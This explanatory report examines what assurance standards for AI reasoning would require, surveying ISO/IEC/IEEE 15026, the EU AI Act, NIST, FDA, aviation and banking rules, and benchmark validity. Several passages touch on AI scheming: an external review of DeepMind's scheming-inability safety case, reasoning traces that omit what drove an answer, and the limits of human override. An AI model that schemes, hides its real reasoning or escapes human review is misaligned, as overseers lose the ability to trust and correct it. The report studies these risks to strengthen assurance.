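# Assurance standards for AI reasoning: what they would require and whether current methods can meet them

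## What assurance is, and what it means to assure reasoning

In engineering, assurance is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, based on evidence that other people can examine. Airline passengers depend on it for aircraft software they will never read, and regulators ask for it before a reactor starts up or a medical device reaches patients. AI developers now sell reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and use them to build agents, which are programs that pursue a task by operating other software. An assurance standard for such a system is an agreement on what its maker must show, and to whom, before it is sensible to rely on the system for consequential work.

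A hypothetical company sells hospitals a reasoning model that reads each prescription a doctor enters, together with the patient's record. The model either passes the order or warns of a problem, such as a dose too high for failing kidneys or two drugs that interact badly. The company claims that the model makes at most one dangerous miss in 10,000 orders for adult inpatients. A dangerous miss is an order that could seriously harm the patient and that the model passes without a warning. A hospital that believes the claim may have its pharmacists check fewer orders by hand, so patients may be harmed if the claim is false.

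### Claim, argument and evidence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the 15026 family of international standards, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the engineers' association IEEE. Part 1, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A note to the definition adds that assurance is always about a claim. Strictly, then, calling a model "assured" can only mean that somebody has made a definite claim about it and supported that claim.

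Evidence is any observation or record that bears on the claim, such as a test result, a log or a proof. The argument connects the evidence to the claim by inference. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, describes this connection as the claim's warrant. Suppose the prescription company ran its system on 40,000 old orders and found two dangerous misses. The claim is about orders that doctors will enter next year, so the company has to argue that next year's patients resemble last year's, that pharmacists labelled the dangerous orders correctly, and that the system it tested is the system it sells. Any of these can be false even if the test results are accurate.

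Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), calls the whole structure an "assurance case" and defines it as an "auditable artefact" whose argument for a claim is convincing and sound, rests on tangible evidence and holds within a given context. (When the claim is about safety, it is usually called a safety case.) "Sound" has its logical meaning here, so the conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises and every premise must be true. This is hard to meet when a claim rests on samples and expert judgement, unless the claim itself states the uncertainty. The standard in effect requires this, because claims in a convincing argument should be made only to stated levels of validity and confidence. It locates doubt in the inference from supporting claims to the main one, in the scope and relevance of the context, and in the relevance and trustworthiness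 of the evidence.

Part 2 of 15026 sets requirements for the structure of an assurance case but not for the quality of its contents. A well-formed case can contain poor evidence, so its readers, such as hospitals whose supplier cites 15026, still have to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Testing, assuring and certifying

Testing a system means running it and recording what happens, while assuring it means using those records, and whatever else is known, to argue for a claim about how it will behave. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a definition of certification in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. The value of a certificate therefore depends on the criteria. A certificate that a company handles complaints in an orderly way may be accurate but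 have no bearing on whether its system misses something dangerous. The NTIA also said that those who release AI systems should bear the burden of proof for as long as the systems are in use.

Developers score their models on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. NIST, the US standards institute, acknowledges in its draft guidance on these benchmarks that such evaluations cannot meet every objective. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a further NIST draft from August 2026 gives organisations a structured way to build their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital using this method would still have to decide what result is good enough for its patients.

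Specialists in dependable systems have an older reason not to rely on tests alone. When failures must be extremely rare, nobody can run a system long enough to measure their rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers reach that level of confidence by combining tests with an understanding of why the design works, what could make it fail and how one part contains the failure of another. Machine learning developers lack much of this understanding, because they arrive at a model's behaviour through training and experiment and have no design that shows how it works. One miss in 10,000 is a much less demanding target, and a large test can provide direct evidence about it, but only for orders like those in the test.

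Safety-critical industries such as aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about the process and the organisation behind a product. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. One objection was that capability evaluations give valuable evidence about a model's behaviour at one point in time, but cannot alone justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. For the prescription checker, evidence about process and organisation would include who approves an update and what the company does when a pharmacist reports an error it missed.

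### Demonstration and assurance

Assurance must show how rarely a system will fail, whereas a demonstration shows only that it can succeed. If a system succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, while the chance that all $k$ succeed is $p^k$. With $p = 0.9$ and $k = 10$, at least one success is practically certain, but all ten attempts succeed only about 35% of the time. A salesman who can choose which run to show will therefore almost always have a successful one, but a hospital that uses the system is exposed to the failures too.

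Average scores also don't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, noting the share $s$ of runs that succeed, and scoring the task as $(2s-1)^2$. The score is 1 when the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 when exactly half succeed. The agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks.

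Imagine one agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and another that solves every task half the time. Both score 50% on accuracy. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second a consistency of 0. Users of the first can learn which tasks to keep away from it, whereas users of the second can learn nothing of the kind. (An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so consistency is no substitute for being right.)

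Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured reliability through consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They kept safety violations out of the overall score because an average would hide the one catastrophic action in a hundred. Their models date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer ones may do better, but the distinction between what a system can do and how often it fails does not depend on the result.

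### Four things that "reasoning" can mean

People who ask whether an AI system "reasons reliably" may be asking about any of four things. The answer is the verdict the prescription checker returns, either pass or warn. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before the verdict ("kidney function is reduced, so the dose should be halved"). The computation is the arithmetic on the model's internal numbers that produces both the text and the verdict. The agent's actions are what the model does if the hospital connects it to the ordering software, such as holding an order or changing a dose. A standard for one of these does not cover the others, as some claims about the checker show.

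| Object | A claim a hospital might want | A good result that leaves the claim open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | At most one dangerous miss in 10,000 adult inpatient orders | Pharmacists find the traces convincing |
| Reasoning trace | Every warning cites a real entry in the patient's record | The rate of dangerous misses is low |
| Computation | The patient's insurance status has no influence on the verdict | No trace ever mentions insurance |
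| Agent's actions | No dose changes without a doctor's approval | Every verdict in the test was correct |

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat a correct answer that follows an invalid trace as a reasoning failure. They define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that, under stated conditions, repeated demands yield conclusions whose traces are sound, grounded in checked sources, complete enough for the task and stable from one run to the next. Suppose the checker misreads a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 60 and passes a dose that happens to be safe at either weight. If we counted only misses, this would be a success. Pan and colleagues would rightly record a failure, because the same error could harm a later patient whose dose has less margin. They also consider a system reliable when it detects a gap in its own reasoning and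 hands the case to a person.

The step from trace to computation is harder to secure. Pan and colleagues point out that older expert systems exposed their reasoning as explicit rules that anyone could inspect. A language model generates its trace as it generates any other text, and the trace may not reflect what determined the answer. Faithfulness is the researchers' term for the degree to which it does. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites findings that a model's stated reasoning can omit the features that drove its answer. It treats this as the strongest unresolved objection to any rule that requires a retrievable record of reasons, and proposes judging such records by intervention and comparison, never by reading alone. For example, a tester at the hospital might change the kidney result that a trace cites and check whether the verdict changes.

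An agent that takes actions can fail in new ways, even when every answer along the way looks plausible. It can rely on a stale memory, skip a check or exceed its authority. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it. The outcome is wrong, but no single component appears to have failed, so testing the model alone would not find the fault.

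### The four demands

A standard for any of these objects would have to require at least earned confidence, falsifiability, auditability and human override. No published standard appears to set out all four under those names, so they have to be assembled from engineering standards, research proposals and laws that call for human oversight. The closest single text is probably *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google researchers that would base trust in AI agents on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, such as honesty about the limits of their knowledge. The proposal is not binding, and its three properties do not include human override.

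Earned confidence is confidence no greater than the evidence supports, with its uncertainty stated. This restates the 15026 rule about levels of confidence, and it applies to the company's statements about its product. A similar rule, called calibration, applies to the confidence the product reports in its own verdicts. Of the orders the checker calls safe with 80% confidence, about 80% should be safe. Earned confidence can also lapse. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use, so the maker must retest whatever a new model version, prompt or tool affects.

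Falsifiability comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in the 1930s that a theory counts as scientific only if it rules out some possible observation. Astronomers could have refuted Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, by observing that starlight passes the sun without bending. The claim "the model reasons reliably" rules out nothing, because the model's developer can dismiss any error as an unusual case. The prescription claim does rule something out, because it defines failure and states a range of use. Pan and colleagues require both of every reliability claim, along with evidence.

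Even so, a claim about a rate does not rule out any single event, a difficulty Popper discussed. If the true rate is exactly at the company's limit and misses are independent, two or more will occur in 10,000 orders about a quarter of the time, and five or more about four times in a thousand. The company therefore has to state in advance how many misses would make it give up the claim. A checker could also meet the claim without distinguishing dangerous orders from safe ones, either by warning about every order or, where fewer than one order in 10,000 is dangerous, by never warning. The claim would therefore need to include a limit on false alarms and the number of dangerous orders in the test.

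Marchal and colleagues focus instead on the claims an AI system makes. They want an agent to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, as in "this dose is safe unless kidney function has fallen since Monday". Stating these conditions helps the pharmacist with the order in front of her. It does not test the claim about 10,000 orders, because one wrong verdict would not refute that claim.

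Auditability means that an outsider can use the evidence to reconstruct and check what happened. If a patient is harmed, an investigator six months later should be able to find out which version of the model ran, what it read, what it returned and who acted on the output. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, calls auditability the "evidentiary backbone" of trustworthiness and asks for traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs, versioned policies, documented updates to an agent's memory and human override pathways.

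Human override is the power of a person to disregard, reverse or stop what a system does, in time for it to matter. Acting in time is the difficult part. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that AI systems can act faster and at greater scale than human employees and produce more than people can realistically review. It also warns that reviewers are prone to alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine recommends. At the hospital, a pharmacist can easily overrule a warning she thinks is mistaken, because the warning draws her attention to the order. When the system misses a danger, it gives no warning, so she has no particular reason to look at the order even though she has the authority to stop it.

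## What laws and standards require of AI systems today

Several laws and standards include versions of the four demands, usually as duties on companies rather than tests that a system can fail. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed set. It bans some uses of AI and applies its heaviest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

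A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, as it does hiring and credit, or because product-safety law already requires an outside body to assess it. The prescription checker would probably be high-risk for the second reason. In the 2017 case *Snitem*, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. EU device rules require outside assessment of most software that informs treatment.

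### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it performs. Other articles require both the provider (here, the company that sells the checker) and the deployer (the hospital that uses it) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a harmful order comes to light after seven months, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the record, unless another law required it to keep the record longer.

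Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system may become dangerous. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's life. Together they require the provider to publish a claim that a test could contradict, which is a step towards falsifiability. But neither article defines "appropriate" or specifies how many test cases the declared accuracy must be based on. A provider can declare 99% accuracy whether its system got 99 of 100 cases right or 9,900 of 10,000.

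Article 14 is the closest match to human override. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article sets no time limit for an intervention to take effect. It also leaves unclear what a provider must do about orders that the checker wrongly passes, which give the pharmacist no reason to intervene.

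Article 17 concerns the company. It requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reporting and the allocation of responsibility. Article 43 then determines who checks that the provider has met the requirements, a step called conformity assessment:

- For most listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, the provider assesses itself.
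- For biometric systems, the provider may assess itself only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. Otherwise a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, must take part.
- For products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the existing product law, so a notified body would normally examine the prescription checker.

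A substantial modification to an AI system triggers a new assessment. This partly reflects the principle that earlier confidence in a system no longer holds once the system changes, although the provider can plan some changes in advance and have the original assessment cover them.

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products. Legislators wanted to allow time for the necessary standards to appear. Systems already in service on those dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, though Mondaq considers the position of public authorities unclear. A company that sells its checker in July 2028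 and makes no significant design changes afterward may avoid the high-risk rules for a long time.

Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the listed uses but not AI in products, so a rejected loan applicant could invoke it but a patient harmed by an order that the checker passed could not. The article sets no test of whether an explanation is true. A bank might in good faith hand over a model's reasoning trace even though something else determined the answer.

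The Act sets some numerical requirements. Logs must be kept for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. But the articles on high-risk systems set no limit on how often a system may be wrong.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

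Since 1985, EU product legislation has set essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. The Commission assesses each finished standard against the law and the request and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

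Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. A provider may choose another method but must then show that the method satisfies the law. Authorities can also rebut the presumption with evidence that a particular product falls short. The presumption only assigns the burden of proof, so a hospital cannot use it as evidence of whether a system misses overdoses.

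The first standard cited under the AI Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin, *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers who implement the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, which covers the provider's organisation. The citation creates no presumption that a system is accurate, keeps useful logs or allows effective oversight.

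Those subjects belong to standards that were still drafts at their last recorded stage:

| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited; in effect since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent to national standards bodies for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sample dated July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |

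The letters "prEN" mark a draft, and the committee has rearranged the drafts in the 18229 series. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the title of Part 1 as "Logging", and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as "Transparency". Older papers use "Part 2" for a draft on accuracy and robustness, so a claim that a product follows "prEN 18229-2" could refer to either text. The risk-management draft of May 2026 still refers to Part 1 by its former title, which also covered transparency and human oversight.

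Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of these standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. In an earlier letter to the group, the European Commission (2025) had acknowledged that most of the more than 200 registered experts came from industry, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

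The Commission says it cannot dictate the technical content of the standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to cite a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements. The complainant replies that the public should be able to follow how harmonised standards are made, because the Court of Justice held in 2016 that they form part of EU law. The Court has since found an overriding public interest in access to the finished standards. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter during the inquiry that the Court has not decided whether that interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

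On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency from the bodies writing the AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This request is in tension with the effort to produce standards faster. In October the Commission had proposed rules to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when the Commission may use "common specifications", a fallback for when no full standard is ready.

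### Certifying an organisation and certifying a product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against. It is a management-system standard, which means the company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct problems. An outside auditor checks that the company does these things within a stated scope.

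The auditor does not measure the product, so two companies whose checkers miss very different numbers of overdoses could both earn the certificate.

A product standard sets limits for the product itself. The 2013 edition of ISO 15197, the standard for home blood-glucose meters, requires at least 95% of readings to be within 15% of a laboratory reference at higher glucose levels and within 15 milligrams per decilitre at lower ones. A laboratory can test a meter against these limits and fail it, even if the manufacturer runs its quality system well.

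The new European standards fall between these two kinds. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, so its form resembles that of ISO/IEC 42001. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), borrows from product safety. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and explicitly excludes risks to the organisation. Under ordinary corporate risk management, a company might decide that a rare lawsuit over harm to a patient costs less than a redesign. The draft requires the company to assess the harm itself.

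The most widely used general framework in the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary and offers no certificate. Published in January 2023, it has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the context and possible harms, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. Under "measure", the organisation should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable and document the limits within which the results hold. Under "manage", it should have a way to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

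These outcomes come close to earned confidence and human override. But the framework explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation decides how much risk to accept. It is most useful to the hospital as a list of questions for the supplier. A supplier's claim that it "follows the NIST framework" would be hard to refute, because each organisation can select the parts it finds useful.

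### Sectors with sharper rules of evidence

Regulators in medicine, aviation and banking have had to decide what evidence justifies relying on a model, and their rules are more specific.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI models that produce information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It defines credibility as trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. Under the draft, a company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the model's risk based on both how much the decision depends on the model's output and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The company writes a test plan in proportion to that risk, carries it out, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and judges whether the model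 is adequate for its purpose.

One of the FDA's examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. A model sorts trial participants into those who need monitoring in hospital after a dose and those who can go home. If the model alone decides, its influence is high, and a mistake could leave a patient without treatment when the reaction begins. The model's risk is therefore high, and so is the standard of evidence. If the results prove inadequate, the company can collect more evidence, add controls, give the model less influence or reject it. The guidance sets no pass mark, but it encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency early. A regulator can then object to a weak test before the company has favourable results to defend. (The guidance would not govern the prescription checker, which gives advice on individual patients.)

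Aviation regulators do set pass marks. For large aeroplanes, they limit the probability of a failure according to its severity. The limit per flight hour is one in a billion for failures that could destroy the aircraft, about one in ten million for hazardous failures, and about one in 100,000 for major ones. These limits apply to the aircraft's systems as designed and installed, so a machine-learning component has to meet the limits for the failures it could cause.

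The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what evidence could show this for a trained model. Its March 2024 concept paper sorts applications by how much authority the human keeps, from systems that assist a pilot to systems that work with the crew as a team. It adds "learning assurance" to conventional software engineering. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represent them, and verifies both the training process and the trained model. EASA also asks for quantified bounds on how far performance may drop on unseen data. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications. The AI Act applies only in part to aviation and relies on aviation law to incorporate its requirements, according to Mondaq, so EASA's rules will matter more to an aircraft maker than the general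 European standards.

Theoretical bounds for large neural networks are still often too loose to be useful. EASA's concept paper deals with models whose training is finished before approval, and it was not written for an agent that plans its own steps with a general-purpose language model.

Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risks of relying on them, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who understand the model, have no stake in defending it and have enough standing to get it changed. These reviewers were to examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. The supervisors also expected banks to validate models bought from vendors, even where the vendor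 kept the details secret.

A hospital that adopted the same rule would appoint someone outside the purchasing team to look for dangerous orders that the checker had passed. The guidance set no maximum error. It relied on independent challengers and on supervisors who could inspect their work.

### Testability as a legal criterion

American evidence law comes closest to making falsifiability a legal test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the reliability of scientific testimony before a jury hears it. It suggested that they consider:

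- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control its operation
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The majority cited Popper on falsifiability. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote separately that he did not know what it meant to make a theory's scientific status depend on falsifiability, and he suspected that some other judges would not either. The Court called its list of factors flexible, and no single factor is decisive. It set no error rate above which a judge must exclude evidence. In 1999 it extended the judge's task to technical and other expert testimony.

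Judges have already applied the factors to software. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a result from STRmix, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a suspect. It did so partly because laboratories can test the program on mixtures whose contributors they already know. The prescription checker can be tested the same way, on orders that pharmacists have already labelled. A claim that a reasoning trace reflects the model's computation is harder to test, because nobody has a set of labelled computations to compare the trace with.

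These rules were written for witnesses, but a party might offer a machine's output without one. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would cover such cases. If the output would count as expert testimony coming from a human, the court could admit it only if it met the requirements of Rule 702, which now governs experts. The party offering it would have to show that it would help the court, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. Suppose a hospital were sued over an overdose and offered the checker's "pass" as proof that the dose was reasonable. The judge would need to ask, among other things, whether the company had validated the checker on patients like the one who was harmed.

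The judiciary's rules committee published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025, over the Justice Department's opposition, and took comments until 16 February 2026. One objection is that a special rule for machine evidence offered without an expert might encourage parties not to use experts, who can at least answer questions under oath. A proposed rule needs the Supreme Court's approval, and Congress then has time to block it. At the end of 2026, Rule 707 has no legal force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

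### Who should set the threshold

The table compares the main instruments with the four demands. "Threshold" means the instrument sets a measurable limit. "Process" means it requires an activity or a document but leaves someone else to set the limit.

| Instrument | Earned confidence | Falsifiability | Auditability | Human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Process: "appropriate" accuracy | Process: provider declares accuracy and metrics | Threshold: logs kept at least six months | Process, with a two-person threshold for remote biometric identification |
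| prEN 18228 (draft) | Process: provider sets acceptable risk | Process: objective criteria and a test plan | Process: risk management file | Left to other standards |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process: internal audit and review | No specific test | Process: documented procedures | Process: organisation chooses its controls |
| NIST framework | Process: demonstrate validity, record limits | Process: organisation sets its tolerance | Process: documentation | Process: means to override or deactivate |
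| FDA draft guidance | Process: evidence in proportion to risk | Process: plan first, then report departures | Process: report on the model's credibility | No specific test |
| Aviation rules and EASA's work | Threshold: failure probability by severity | Threshold: the same limits | Process: records of data and training | Process: depends on the human's authority |
| SR 11-7 | Process: independent validation | Process: predictions compared with outcomes | Process: model inventory and documentation | Process: limits on a model's use |
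| *Daubert* and Rule 702 | Process: judge weighs the error rate | Process: judge asks about testing | Process: opponent can challenge the basis | No specific test |

Only the aviation rules in the table limit how often a system may fail. Critics of the European approach object that it sets no such limit. The risk-management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One company could accept one dangerous miss in every 1,000 orders and a competitor one in every 100,000, and both could still follow the draft's process. Experts from the industry largely wrote the standards, and for most of the Act's listed uses, the provider also assesses its own conformity. The same company may therefore choose the limit, run the test and declare that it has passed.

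Defenders of the approach reply that the right threshold depends on the use. A general standard has to cover exam scoring, hiring and surgery, which don't even share a unit of error. The same product can also need a stricter limit in one place than in another. Suppose two hospitals each process 500,000 orders a year with a checker that misses one dangerous order in every 10,000 processed, so each would expect 50 misses a year. If pharmacists at the first hospital still review every order and catch four out of five of those misses, ten reach the next stage of care. If the second hospital has stopped this review because it trusts the checker, all 50 reach that stage.

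This is a good argument against putting one number in prEN 18228, but a much weaker one for letting the provider alone choose the number. Aviation regulators handle differences between uses with a scale that sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. The glucose-meter standard covers only one kind of device. Under the FDA's draft guidance, the company proposes the evidence for each case, but the agency can question the plan in advance. In all three, the threshold depends on the use, and someone other than the seller has a say in it.

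The European system leaves room for something similar. A notified body or a market authority can dispute a provider's view of what is appropriate, and standards bodies can write narrower standards for particular products. The risk-management draft also requires the provider to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which gives an assessor some basis for rejecting a very lenient limit. But until a narrower standard exists for prescription checkers, assessors and hospitals comparing suppliers have no agreed number to apply.

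Even without specifying a failure rate, a general standard could require every provider to state, before testing, the metric, the population, the number of cases, the level of statistical confidence and the result that would make it withdraw its claim. The provider could choose a lenient limit, but hospitals could see that limit, compare it with a competitor's and check whether the system had met it.

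## Benchmark results and demonstrations

Developers usually support claims about a model's abilities with benchmark scores. A score depends on the model, but also on the tasks, the harness, the grader and the number of attempts. The harness is the software that connects the model to a task, and it controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and how much it can remember.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes most of the procedure for producing one such score. FrontierMath consists of 338 very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. The test harness lets a model think and run Python code until it has used a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model that reaches 660,000 tokens must submit its answer in its next message. The grader runs the submitted code and awards one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The same model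 might score lower with a much smaller token limit, or higher if the grader gave partial credit.

Pass rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In some of the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker gets several tries at extracting dangerous help, and the model passes only if it never gives any. If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the model passes 99% of trials with one attack but only 37% of trials with 100.

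### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score reflects how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, used for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

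| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort, so changing the harness made more difference than any change in effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later supported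 it.

Astra's two best scores are useful for different purposes. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use the model. Comparing scores across harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large gain over 7.8%.

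### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. For example, a company could give its AI prescription checker a pharmacology exam and report the result as "medication safety". The exam would mostly test knowledge of drugs, but the checker also has to notice that a patient's last kidney test is three weeks old.

Tasks that look similar can differ a lot in how difficult they are for a model. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment with management consultants. AI improved their work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who did not.

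ARC-AGI-3 raises the same problem. Its standard harness partly tests how well a model takes notes. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, and thinks such a system should manage under those conditions. OpenAI thinks the harness hides what its models can do. Both could accept every number in the table and still disagree about which column measures the ability to learn. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

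The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from real bugs and feature requests in public software projects. The model sees the description and the code, writes a change, and passes if the change satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

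OpenAI also found that all three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. This is called contamination, which means the answers were in the training data. A model can therefore pass a task by reproducing a memorized answer. It can also fail a task despite writing working code.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a final human judgement marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. Over eight months, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and the latter is about 587 tasks. Since the pipeline left 531 tasks unmarked, at least 56 of those passes must have been on tasks it had marked as broken. Some broken tasks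 have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

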